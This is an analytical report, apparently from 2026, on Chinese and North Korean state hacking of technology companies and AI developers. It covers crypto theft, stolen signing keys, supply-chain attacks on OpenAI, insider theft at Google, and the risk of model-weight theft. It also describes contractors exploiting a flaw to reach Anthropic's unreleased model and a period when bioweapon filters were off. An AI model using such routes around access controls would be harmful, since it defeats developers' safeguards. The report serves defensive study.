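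Governments count more cautiously. The MSMT includes only thefts it can attribute with high certainty, which total $2.8 billion from January 2024 to September 2025. TraderTraitor took about 91 percent of that. The US State Department later put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

North Korea can't spend everything it steals, because brokers take a cut and the companies that issue dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze them. TRM Labs reports that issuers and others froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft, while the thieves still held $2.4 billion in currencies that no issuer can freeze. The MSMT believes the thieves had cashed out all the Bybit money by September 2025.

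Even the share of stolen money that gets through matters a great deal to North Korea's small economy. The MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency theft brought in about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024, which implies total foreign currency income of around $3.6 billion. The $2.4 billion from Binance would equal two-thirds of that total.

### Weapons technology and political intelligence

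There is also good evidence that North Korea hacks to steal weapons technology, though the value of that technology is harder to measure. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of Andariel, with extorting American hospitals and using the ransoms to pay for servers. The group then allegedly used those servers to steal from NASA, the US Air Force and defence companies. The MSMT says that stolen South Korean designs helped North Korea develop submarine-launched missiles faster.

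Political intelligence is the hardest aim to assess. Investigators have many of the deceptive emails that Kimsuky sends to officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers, but much less evidence of what Pyongyang learned from the replies. North Korean hackers target even friendly governments. Konni has spied on Russian officials since at least 2012, and Russia now buys North Korean weapons.

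The public evidence suggests that North Korea's hackers put money first, and they probably do. The MSMT thinks that the 110 Research Institute, which concentrates on raising revenue, has more hackers than any other part of the RGB. But theft is also easier to see than spying, because an exchange soon notices that billions are missing, while a researcher may never learn that someone copied their inbox.

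North Korea's hacking groups don't keep strictly to their specialities. TraderTraitor broke into the Chinese drone maker DJI in December 2024 to get drone research, and Konni has begun to hack for money. An AI developer can't rule out a group just because it usually robs cryptocurrency exchanges.

### How a poor country does it

According to defectors and South Korean officials, North Korea starts selecting hackers at school, sending children who are good at mathematics to special schools, such as Kumsong in Pyongyang, and then to a leading university or military college. Some of these students are very good; a team from Kim Chaek University of Technology came eighth in the 2019 world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. The MSMT reports that Moranbong University supplies the RGB with talented graduates, often from well-connected families. North Korea can assign its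 best young programmers to hacking, whereas in most countries such people can choose a well-paid job at a technology company.

The work needs little equipment, and many of the thefts begin with a message to one employee. In 2024, CryptoCore's hackers posed as recruiters and contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies.

North Korea's IT worker program depends on other countries. The MSMT estimates that China hosted 1,000 to 1,500 of the workers in early 2025, and Russia 150 to 300. Many live in groups of four or five, according to Gerut. Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies have also worked on North Korea's internet connections, which lets more people do the same jobs from inside North Korea.

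Stolen cryptocurrency mostly goes through Chinese brokers, who pay out ordinary money through Chinese bank accounts. A theft can fail without their help. In March 2024 a developer at the online game Munchables, probably a North Korean IT worker, took $62.5 million, cashed out only about $6,000 and returned the funds the next day.

MSMT governments gave Beijing the names, photographs and bank details of some of these brokers, and report no sign that it acted on the information. But China did send groups of North Korean workers home throughout 2024. It also has its own reasons to object, since North Korean hackers steal from Chinese companies too.

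### Is AI itself a target?

Most of the evidence suggests that Pyongyang values AI as a tool, a means of disguise and a source of income. IT workers use it to invent identities and do their jobs. According to Gerut, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. TraderTraitor has accounts with ChatGPT and the Chinese service DeepSeek, according to the MSMT. *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers told Bloomberg the group's recent techniques suggest wider use of AI.

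North Korean IT workers seek jobs at AI companies, but also at web developers and blockchain companies, which suggests they mainly want well-paid remote work. The MSMT's list of stolen technology that North Korea has put to use covers semiconductors, uranium processing, air defence and missiles, but not AI.

The best evidence that AI technology is a target is that Kimsuky has applied for remote jobs at AI companies, according to the MSMT. Kimsuky is a spying group, so it has less reason than an IT worker to want the salary. But the MSMT doesn't name the companies, and it suggests a different motive, which is to gain experience that helps with later hacking.

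North Korea also does its own AI research, so it would have some use for stolen methods. It founded an AI research institute in 2013. Hyuk Kim, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reported in a January 2024 survey of the country's AI research that North Korean scientists had applied machine learning to Covid-19, nuclear reactor safety and war-gaming. In 2025 state media showed Kim Jong Un inspecting attack drones said to use AI. These are specific applications, not the training of frontier models. Better methods could help with them, but a frontier model's weights would be less useful to a country with so few advanced chips, especially as anyone can download DeepSeek's models for free.

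North Korea could profit even from AI secrets it has no use for. In 2024 its hackers offered stolen NASA data to Stormous, a Russian-speaking ransomware group. North Korean IT workers who were fired have threatened to publish their former employers' source code or give it to competitors. A worker who took a job at an AI developer for the salary could do the same with its training code.

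## What have Chinese state hackers taken from technology companies?

Chinese state hackers often take things from technology companies that help them break in somewhere else, such as sign-in keys, source code, passwords and engineers' email, while North Korea's hackers mostly want money. The best-documented Chinese cases run from 2009 to 2025, and several victims found out months or years after the intruders arrived.

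### Google's login code

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China on its corporate network. Security researchers call it Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed a month later that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and had targeted at least 20 other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals. Google didn't say how long the intruders had been in its network. It thought they mainly wanted to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists and had largely failed. They got into two accounts but saw only subject lines and account details such as the creation date.

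Esler (2010), in *Google's response to being attacked by China*, blamed the attack on deceptive messages aimed at particular people. He published this within hours of Google's announcement, so it can't have rested on much investigation, but Microsoft soon confirmed that an unpatched flaw in its Internet Explorer browser was one of the ways the attackers got in.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside security experts, gave a fuller account of what the intruders wanted 14 years later, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It reported that the Aurora group looked for the source code that handles logins and for the engineers who wrote it. The group also wanted to know where companies kept the cryptographic keys behind their login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Someone with those keys can get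 into accounts without a password.

Google traced the attack to China but did not accuse the Chinese government. *Google's New Approach* (Villeneuve, 2010) called the government's role unclear. The attackers' interest in activists' email suggests a state was involved, since criminals have little use for it. The board also reported that Google had linked "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558, a group that works for China, to the Aurora attacks and to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA. The RSA thieves took the secret keys behind login codes that tens of millions of people used. One shared entity is fairly weak evidence of a connection across 14 years, though the interest in keys is consistent.

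### Reaching clients through their IT suppliers

Many companies pay managed service providers to run their computers, which requires giving the providers access. The group APT10 began breaking into these providers in 2014, in a campaign that researchers named Cloud Hopper. In one case it planted malicious software on a provider's servers to steal passwords, according to Dark Reading's *Justice Department Ties 2 Chinese Nationals to Notorious APT10 Group*. It then used providers' networks to enter their clients' networks and take intellectual property and confidential business data, according to the indictment described in CRN's *U.S. Justice Department Indicts Chinese Hackers For Targeting MSPs*.

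In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two alleged members of APT10, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, and accused them of working with the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. The thefts continued into 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*. Dark Reading's *US Indicts 2 APT10 Members for Years-Long Hacking Campaign* (2018) reports at least 45 victim companies, some of which the group attacked directly.

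The indictment describes specific people and methods, but it is an accusation, and it is hard to tell what the clients lost. MSSP Alert noted that press reports had named IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise among the providers, and that IBM said it had no evidence that hackers took sensitive data. Clients depend on their provider's records to find out what happened, and the provider has an obvious incentive not to investigate thoroughly.

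### The key to Microsoft's email

In 2023, Storm-0558 forged login tokens with a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When someone signs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that the user's browser sends with each request. The provider signs its tokens with a secret key, and its other systems accept any token with a valid signature. Someone who steals the key can therefore make a token in any user's name.

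Two failures at Microsoft made the old key so powerful, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but some of Microsoft's business services did not check which kind of key had signed a token. The stolen key therefore opened essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations.

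The hackers used the key selectively. They read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, and they had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. They broke into the email accounts of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing. The key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud services, but Microsoft found no sign that the hackers tried this and thinks they were limiting the risk of detection.

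The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, about a month after the first known break-in. Its analysts had built an alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", using a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department had not bought that licence, so it could not check its own records to see what the intruders had read.

When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Its investigators had drawn up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023, Microsoft publicly said the most probable one was that a crashing system had saved the key in a diagnostic file and the hackers had then reached that file during an intrusion in 2021. Two months later, Microsoft told the board it had found no such file, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024.

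Storm-0558 did break into Microsoft's network in 2021. The group had already compromised the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a small telecommunications software company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer a company login, and the hackers used it to enter the network. They were there from April to August and searched for documents about how Microsoft manages identity. They could plausibly have stolen the key then, in which case the theft went unnoticed for about two years, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that they did.

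The attribution to Storm-0558 is better supported than most. Microsoft recognised servers connected with the group and obtained the software the hackers used to sign the tokens. US investigators used a legal order to get a copy of a server the hackers had rented, and the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA each analysed it. The evidence that Storm-0558 works for the Chinese government is harder to check. The board's main statement on this cites a Microsoft blog post and a source listed only as "Anonymized".

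### The SharePoint attacks

By 7 July 2025 hackers were trying to exploit flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The flaws affected only servers that customers ran themselves, not Microsoft's online version. Microsoft (2025) reported that intruders installed a small program that sent them the server's machine keys, which the server uses to check that data is genuine. Microsoft told customers to install the update and replace these keys, because a stolen key can still work on an updated server.

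Microsoft attributed attacks on SharePoint to two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, because the attacks matched their earlier methods. Linen Typhoon has stolen intellectual property since 2012. Microsoft also named Storm-2603, which it judged with moderate confidence to be based in China. Storm-2603 started installing ransomware on 18 July, and Microsoft could not determine the group's goals. By then many kinds of attackers were using the same SharePoint flaws, so a SharePoint break-in that summer is weak evidence of Chinese state involvement on its own.

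The early victim counts were too high. Insurance Journal's *Tally of Microsoft Victims Surges to 400 as Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025) reported an estimate of about 400 organisations from the Dutch security company Eye Security. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*, the company had found 396 compromised systems belonging to at least 145 organisations in 41 countries. Microsoft did not say which documents, if any, the two state groups took. The attacks are much better evidence of how fast Chinese groups can use a new flaw than of what they steal with it.

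### Source code and the flaws in it

The clearest thefts of source code were by a group that Google calls UNC5221. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes its intrusions into American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. BRICKSTORM is the group's main backdoor, a hidden program that lets intruders return whenever they like. The intruders went unnoticed for more than a year on average. By then many victims had deleted their logs, so investigators often could not work out how the group had got in. In at least one case it used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

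The hackers often moved from unmonitored network equipment to the systems that manage a company's virtual machines (simulated computers that can share one physical server). From there they could copy a whole machine, such as the one that stored everyone's passwords, and read the copy without switching it on, so the security software installed on it never ran. In several cases they logged in to the company's internal code store with a real employee's password and downloaded entire projects. They also read the email of developers and system administrators.

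Google suspects that the group is Chinese but does not say which agency it serves. The evidence includes the hackers' choice of mailboxes, some of which belonged to people whose work matched Beijing's economic and intelligence interests. The hackers also copied most of the machines between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. In December 2025, US and Canadian agencies attributed the use of Brickstorm to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Other researchers treat UNC5221 as the same group as Silk Typhoon, but Google does not.

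Stolen source code makes it easier to find flaws in a product and then attack the people who use it. Yoder and colleagues think this is one reason the group chose technology companies. A single theft from F5, a Seattle company, could affect many organizations because its BIG-IP products direct and filter traffic for government agencies and most of the largest American companies. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US financial regulator, disclosed on 15 October 2025 that state hackers had been in the company's development systems for a long time. They had taken parts of the BIG-IP source code, information about flaws that F5 had not yet repaired, and technical details about a small percentage of customers. F5 had known since 9 August, but the Justice Department had approved a delay in telling the public.

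Most of what is known about the break-in comes from Insurance Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025), a Bloomberg story that relies on unnamed people, some of whom F5 had briefed. They said the hackers got in late in 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against F5's advice to its customers. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year, probably so the logs of their arrival would expire. If the dates are right, F5 took about 20 months to find them. F5's security chief later conceded in the company's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that its controls had been "uneven".

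F5 blamed a "nation-state" without naming one. The same unnamed people blamed China and said the hackers had used Brickstorm. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that F5 sent its customers a guide to finding Brickstorm, which is consistent with the unnamed people's account. China is the most likely culprit, but the public case is weaker than the one against Storm-0558 because no named source has made the accusation and nobody has published the forensic evidence.

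Two outside security firms reviewed F5's code and found no sign that the hackers had altered it. A hidden change would have reached customers in the next update, as happened with SolarWinds. As of late October 2025, F5 had not seen anyone exploit the flaws the hackers learned about in the theft. The hackers may never have got much use out of those flaws, since F5 released fixes for the serious ones when it announced the theft. But they may have had the list of flaws for months before that, and a careful group would have used it sparingly.

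### Chip makers

China's shortage of advanced chips gives its hackers a strong reason to target the companies that make them. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* describes three groups that sent deceptive emails to Taiwan's semiconductor industry between March and June 2025. One posed as a job-seeking graduate of National Taiwan University and wrote to recruiters at companies that make, package and test chips. Another posed as an investment firm and approached bank analysts who follow the industry. These analysts learn a lot about chip makers' orders and plans, and their employers may be easier to hack than the chip makers themselves. The third group sent fake security warnings to steal passwords from a chip company.

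Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls all three groups state-sponsored. Its technical evidence is mostly shared tools. The group posing as a graduate used a backdoor that Proofpoint had previously seen only from APT41. But the programs and servers used with it differed from APT41's usual ones, so Proofpoint treats the two as separate groups.

Proofpoint had seen only sporadic attacks on the chip industry before March 2025. Its researcher Mark Kelly told The Japan Times (2025) that hackers were going after organisations they had never targeted before. Proofpoint also notes that many established Chinese groups have moved from email to attacks on network equipment. An email security company can't easily see those attacks, so its report may miss the most capable hackers interested in Taiwanese chips.

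A contractor may be behind at least one of these email operations. *Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced infrastructure that Proofpoint had also documented. It concluded that the hackers using it probably only break into email accounts, perhaps under a government contract, and leave the rest of the operation to other groups. Chinese agencies do buy email access from contractors, as i-Soon's price per inbox shows.

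Proofpoint reported attempts but did not confirm that anyone stole a chip design. An older case provides better evidence of theft. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chinese hackers had access to the network of NXP, a large Dutch chip maker, from late 2017 until early 2020 and took chip designs.

### Why AI developers are exposed to the same thefts

Except for the chip designs, the hackers in these cases mostly left finished products alone. A spy gains little by stealing BIG-IP, which anyone can buy, or SharePoint, which already runs on customers' own servers. Customers don't get the source code. This pattern should not reassure AI developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't give customers the weights of their best models either. To a thief, those weights are more like F5's source code than F5's product.

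These cases are strong evidence that Chinese groups can steal algorithmic secrets. They are weaker evidence that these groups could copy a large model undetected, because the stolen files were far smaller than a frontier model's weights.

AI developers also depend on the kinds of suppliers these groups attack. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and a developer's staff may sign in through an outside identity service or keep code with an outside host. Good security at a developer would not have stopped someone with Microsoft's signing key from reading the developer's Exchange Online email. The developer might not hear about such a weakness, since the Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws in their own systems when customers have no patch to install.

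An AI developer can avoid some of these failures. It can keep detailed logs for longer than a year, which would have helped many of UNC5221's victims learn how the group got in. It can monitor network equipment as closely as laptops. Before it connects a start-up it has bought to its network, it can check the new employees' computers, which Microsoft failed to do properly with Affirmed Networks. None of these measures is unusual, and Microsoft and F5 both had far more security experience than a young AI company does.

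Outsiders might not learn of a similar theft from an AI developer. F5 disclosed its breach under a rule for publicly traded companies, and a private company has no such duty to investors at large. Aurora hit more than two dozen companies, but according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google was the only one that both confirmed the attack and publicly attributed it to China.

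## Have AI companies themselves been hacked by these states?

Yes, but few attacks on AI developers have been publicly attributed to China or North Korea, and the two best documented both involved OpenAI. In 2024, hackers probably working from China tried to trick OpenAI's staff into installing spyware, apparently without success. In 2026, malicious code that Google and CrowdStrike attribute to North Korea ran in the process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. Intruders have taken more from OpenAI and Anthropic in other breaches, but nobody has publicly linked those to either state.

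### The SugarGh0st emails

In May 2024, a few people connected with one American AI company received an email that seemed to come from a ChatGPT user with a problem. The sender used a free email account and attached a zip file called "some problems.zip". Opening the shortcut inside would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages while secretly installing SugarGh0st, a program that lets an intruder remotely record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files.

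Proofpoint's *Security Brief* counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to a single leading AI organisation that it did not name. OpenAI identified itself as that organisation in October. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), named after the hacking group, describes the same attachment and says the hackers emailed employees' work and personal accounts. After a tip from an outside security team, OpenAI contacted the employees and found that its filters had already blocked the emails to their work accounts. OpenAI says the attempts failed. But a company's filters don't normally cover personal accounts, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happened to the emails sent there.

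The attribution to China rests mainly on language. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an old and widely available tool that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use. Cisco Talos, the security research team that first described SugarGh0st in November 2023, thought its operators spoke Chinese. Proofpoint found the same language traces in the group's earlier campaigns but had nothing else to strengthen the attribution. Microsoft lists China as SweetSpecter's origin, but under one of its temporary "Storm" names. None of this identifies a government agency. The group's earlier targets make a state customer plausible, since they included a South Asian government organisation, an American telecommunications company and an international media organisation, but they are as consistent with a contractor like i-Soon as with an intelligence officer.

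There is better evidence that the hackers wanted AI technology. They targeted AI specialists and asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel", and Proofpoint thinks they were probably after unpublished information about generative AI. Proofpoint also notes that the emails coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about American plans to limit China's access to such AI. This evidence is weaker, because Proofpoint first saw the malicious attachment that same day, so the hackers had probably prepared it before the story appeared. They could still have been reacting to earlier American restrictions.

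### The poisoned library

On 31 March 2026 hackers released two malicious versions of Axios, a free software library that programmers download about 100 million times a week. They had taken over the account of the person who maintains it. Google attributed the attack to the North Korean group UNC1069, according to The Hacker News (2026). CrowdStrike blames Stardust Chollima, its name for the same group.

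One of OpenAI's automated processes downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. That process had access to the certificate Macs use to check that apps such as ChatGPT come from OpenAI. With the certificate, the hackers could have passed off their own software as OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that they probably did not get it, because of when the malicious code ran and when the certificate was loaded. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and made its Mac users update their apps. It found no sign that the hackers had reached user data or intellectual property. OpenAI doesn't name an attacker, so the link to North Korea depends on the security companies' findings.

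Nothing suggests that the hackers were targeting OpenAI specifically. The group is best known for stealing cryptocurrency, and the malicious versions could infect anyone who installed them. But the hackers got further than SweetSpecter had, because their code ran in the process that produces OpenAI's software.

Kimsuky also tried to get into AI companies by applying for remote jobs, but no result is publicly known. Linwei Ding did not need to break into Google to take its AI secrets because he worked there.

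### Breaches with no known link to either state

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, attributes this account to two unnamed people. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, which would mean the hacker took no model weights.

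OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no links to a foreign state. OpenAI later told Fox Business that it had also informed its board and had fixed the flaw behind the breach.

After the forum breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said it was for leaking other information, and called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it. His memo is evidence that an insider thought the defences were weak, but it doesn't link the breach to China.

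In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies, which pay people to rate and correct a model's answers, exploited a flaw to get an access key from Anthropic. They used models they had no permission to use, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarises a risk report that Anthropic published in August, says the route stayed open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic says nobody stole a model by copying its weights. If the contractors had done so, Anthropic could not have contained the breach, as it did within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

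Bloomberg's reporting in April probably concerns the same incident. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg found that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model, with help from a member who worked for a contractor. The group gathers information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A spy would be unlikely to show reporters the access, but a spy in the same job could have exploited the same flaw to use a powerful unreleased model or to collect its answers for distillation.

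OpenAI had another breach in May 2026, through a second poisoned library, TanStack. This time the malicious code reached two employees' computers and took passwords or similar credentials from some of OpenAI's internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the signing certificates for its apps. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says OpenAI had begun tightening its controls after the Axios attack, but the two computers did not yet have the new settings. It names no attacker. OpenAI also says that a November 2025 breach at Mixpanel, which analysed website traffic for OpenAI, may have exposed the names and email addresses of people who build software with OpenAI's models. Such a list would help an attacker write convincing fake emails to AI specialists, but OpenAI does not indicate that a state was involved.

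### What CrowdStrike's percentages measure

CrowdStrike describes a problem far larger than these cases. In June 2026 it published a study of attacks on the technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026, announcing it under the headline "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build" (CrowdStrike, 2026). The study covers hardware, software, semiconductors, and IT services and consulting, so AI developers can only be a small part of it.

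Two of its figures are widely cited: China's share of state-sponsored attacks, at over 58 percent, and a North Korean share of nearly half. They add up to more than 100 percent because they are shares of different totals.

| Figure | Whose attacks | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 58.5% | Groups linked to China | State-sponsored targeted intrusions on technology companies, leaving out Famous Chollima |
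| 47% | Famous Chollima | State-sponsored hands-on intrusions on technology companies |
| 65% | Criminals | All hands-on intrusions on technology companies |

Famous Chollima is CrowdStrike's name for a North Korean group that gets its people hired for remote IT jobs. In a hands-on intrusion, a person works inside the victim's network instead of leaving malicious software to run by itself. A North Korean who logs in to an employer's laptop under a false name can therefore count as an intruder.

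CrowdStrike excluded Famous Chollima when calculating China's 58.5 percent share because the group's many operations would have skewed the result, TechInformed reports. Other North Korean groups accounted for 22 percent, Iran for 14.6 percent and Russia for 4.9 percent. The exclusion is defensible, since seeking a salary is a different problem from stealing source code, but it may determine which country ranks first. If both figures counted the same kind of intrusion, China would account for about 31 percent of all state-sponsored intrusions (58.5 percent of the 53 percent that were not Famous Chollima's) and North Korea for about 59 percent. This is only an illustration, because CrowdStrike uses different terms for the two categories.

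The number of intrusions may also be small. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no counts, but the smallest total that produces those four shares is 41, with 24 intrusions for China, nine for North Korea, six for Iran and two for Russia. If the total was 41, attributing one more or one fewer of those intrusions to China would change its share by more than two percentage points.

North Korea's 47 percent is a share of the hands-on intrusions by states only. Criminals carried out 65 percent of all hands-on intrusions, which leaves at most 35 percent for states, so Famous Chollima's share of the total is no more than about 16 percent. *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*, a TechRadar story (Collins, 2026), puts that share almost three times too high in its headline.

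CrowdStrike's evidence that the Chinese groups wanted AI is mostly indirect. It treats AI as "the prize" in its press release, but in the accompanying blog post it more cautiously calls AI capabilities "likely a high-value target". It infers this from China's push for technological self-sufficiency and from the fact that five Chinese groups attacked technology companies more than any other industry.

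The blog post's examples don't make the case much stronger. Sunrise Panda went after email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might lead to government messages. Warp Panda broke into North American technology companies and kept its access, but CrowdStrike doesn't say what it took. Murky Panda tried likely passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations in many industries. The press release says the campaign "impacted" them, which could suggest that the group got into all of them. Neither document names an AI developer as a victim or identifies a stolen model. CrowdStrike also says Chinese groups use technology companies to reach those companies' customers, which would explain many of the same intrusions.

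A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking, and rejected what the spokesperson called smears.

CrowdStrike mostly sees the networks of companies that buy its software or call it in after a breach. Its figures may not include a developer that relies on its own security team or on one of CrowdStrike's competitors. They may also miss a break-in through a router that can't run CrowdStrike's software, or an engineer who photographs a screen. North American companies suffered 45 percent of the hands-on intrusions in the sector, but that could partly reflect where CrowdStrike has its customers. The study is good evidence that Chinese groups often attack technology companies, but it can't establish how often they attack AI developers or how often they succeed.

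### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of 5 December 2026, no developer, court or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, by a state or anyone else. Weights have leaked, though. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked a version of an older model. In both cases the developer had already given outsiders a copy, and neither leak has been publicly linked to China or North Korea.

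Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) covers a report that found OpenAI and Anthropic lack sufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks. The finding is about their defences and doesn't show that a state has breached them.

The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that states have not stolen model weights many times, because at least one theft would probably have come to light by now. Many people at a developer would probably hear about the theft of such a large file, and employees of these companies do talk to reporters. If a Chinese company released a copied model, others could also compare it with the original. But a single careful theft, with the copy kept for a government's private use, could easily remain secret. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)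 warns that evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly and that waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. This applies especially to espionage, because the thief tries to leave no evidence.

The silence is much weaker evidence about algorithmic secrets, which a thief can take with far less risk of anyone noticing.

### Why a theft might stay hidden

AI developers have sometimes needed outsiders to tell them about a problem. A tip alerted OpenAI to the SweetSpecter emails, and another alerted Anthropic to the contractors' use of its models.

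Anthropic also had a gap in its monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its models. It also switched off the logging of anything those filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had access, and outside companies had vetted them, often poorly. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of those companies.

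When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model read everything the contractors had typed and look for dangerous biology. Staff then checked the most worrying conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But that search was not designed to catch someone collecting answers to train a rival model. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

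A company that detects a theft may have little reason to announce it. Breach notification laws mostly protect personal data. OpenAI's executives reasoned similarly in 2023, when they did not announce a breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The public learned of it from a newspaper more than a year later. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report stolen weights to the state, but only if the theft leads to death or injury. Investors and customers would not welcome the news, and investigators may ask a company to wait, as F5's delay shows.

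The public record probably overrepresents failed attacks, because they are easier for companies to talk about. OpenAI published the SweetSpecter case itself, and the case made its defences look good. OpenAI also promptly disclosed the Axios and TanStack attacks, including the theft of credentials, but it could hardly have kept them secret while asking its Mac users to install new versions of their apps.

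Keeping a breach private also makes it harder to find out who was behind it. The FBI can compare an intruder's servers and methods with those from other cases, and with intelligence that no company has. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the breach in 2023, so as far as the public knows, the belief that the forum hacker worked alone rests only on the company's own judgment.

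## How do insiders carry AI secrets to China?

In the known cases, insiders mostly copy files while still employed and then leave to join or found another company. Few of these cases involve an intelligence service. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit. The judge later threw out the part of the verdict that concerned the Chinese government, and both sides are appealing.

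### How Ding copied Google's files

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software that helped graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, run more efficiently in Google's data centres. This job gave him access to many of the documents he later took.

The documents described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its models. They covered its own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* calls part of that software the "brain" of the data centre because it decides which jobs run on which hardware. None of the seven categories of secrets in the case included model weights. But China is short of advanced chips, so ways to get more out of each one would be valuable there.

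Ding pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. He transferred 1,255 documents this way between spring 2022 and spring 2023, about 14,000 pages by the government's estimate. The charges covered a smaller set, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the material containing trade secrets at more than 2,000 pages.

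Google had guards, cameras and badge readers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of March 2024. Prosecutors said Ding got around the badge readers by having a colleague scan his badge at an American office while he was in China. Google became suspicious only in December 2023, when it noticed him uploading more files from China. He told its investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Within days he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and downloaded the earlier uploads to his own computer.

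Ding resigned on 26 December. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It searched its records and found a year of uploads that had begun about 19 months earlier. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

### The companies in China

In June 2022, soon after the copying began, Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. Prosecutors said the salary was about 100,000 yuan a month (roughly $15,000). In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (IANS, 2026) reports that MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that runs a programme for start-ups, gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake.

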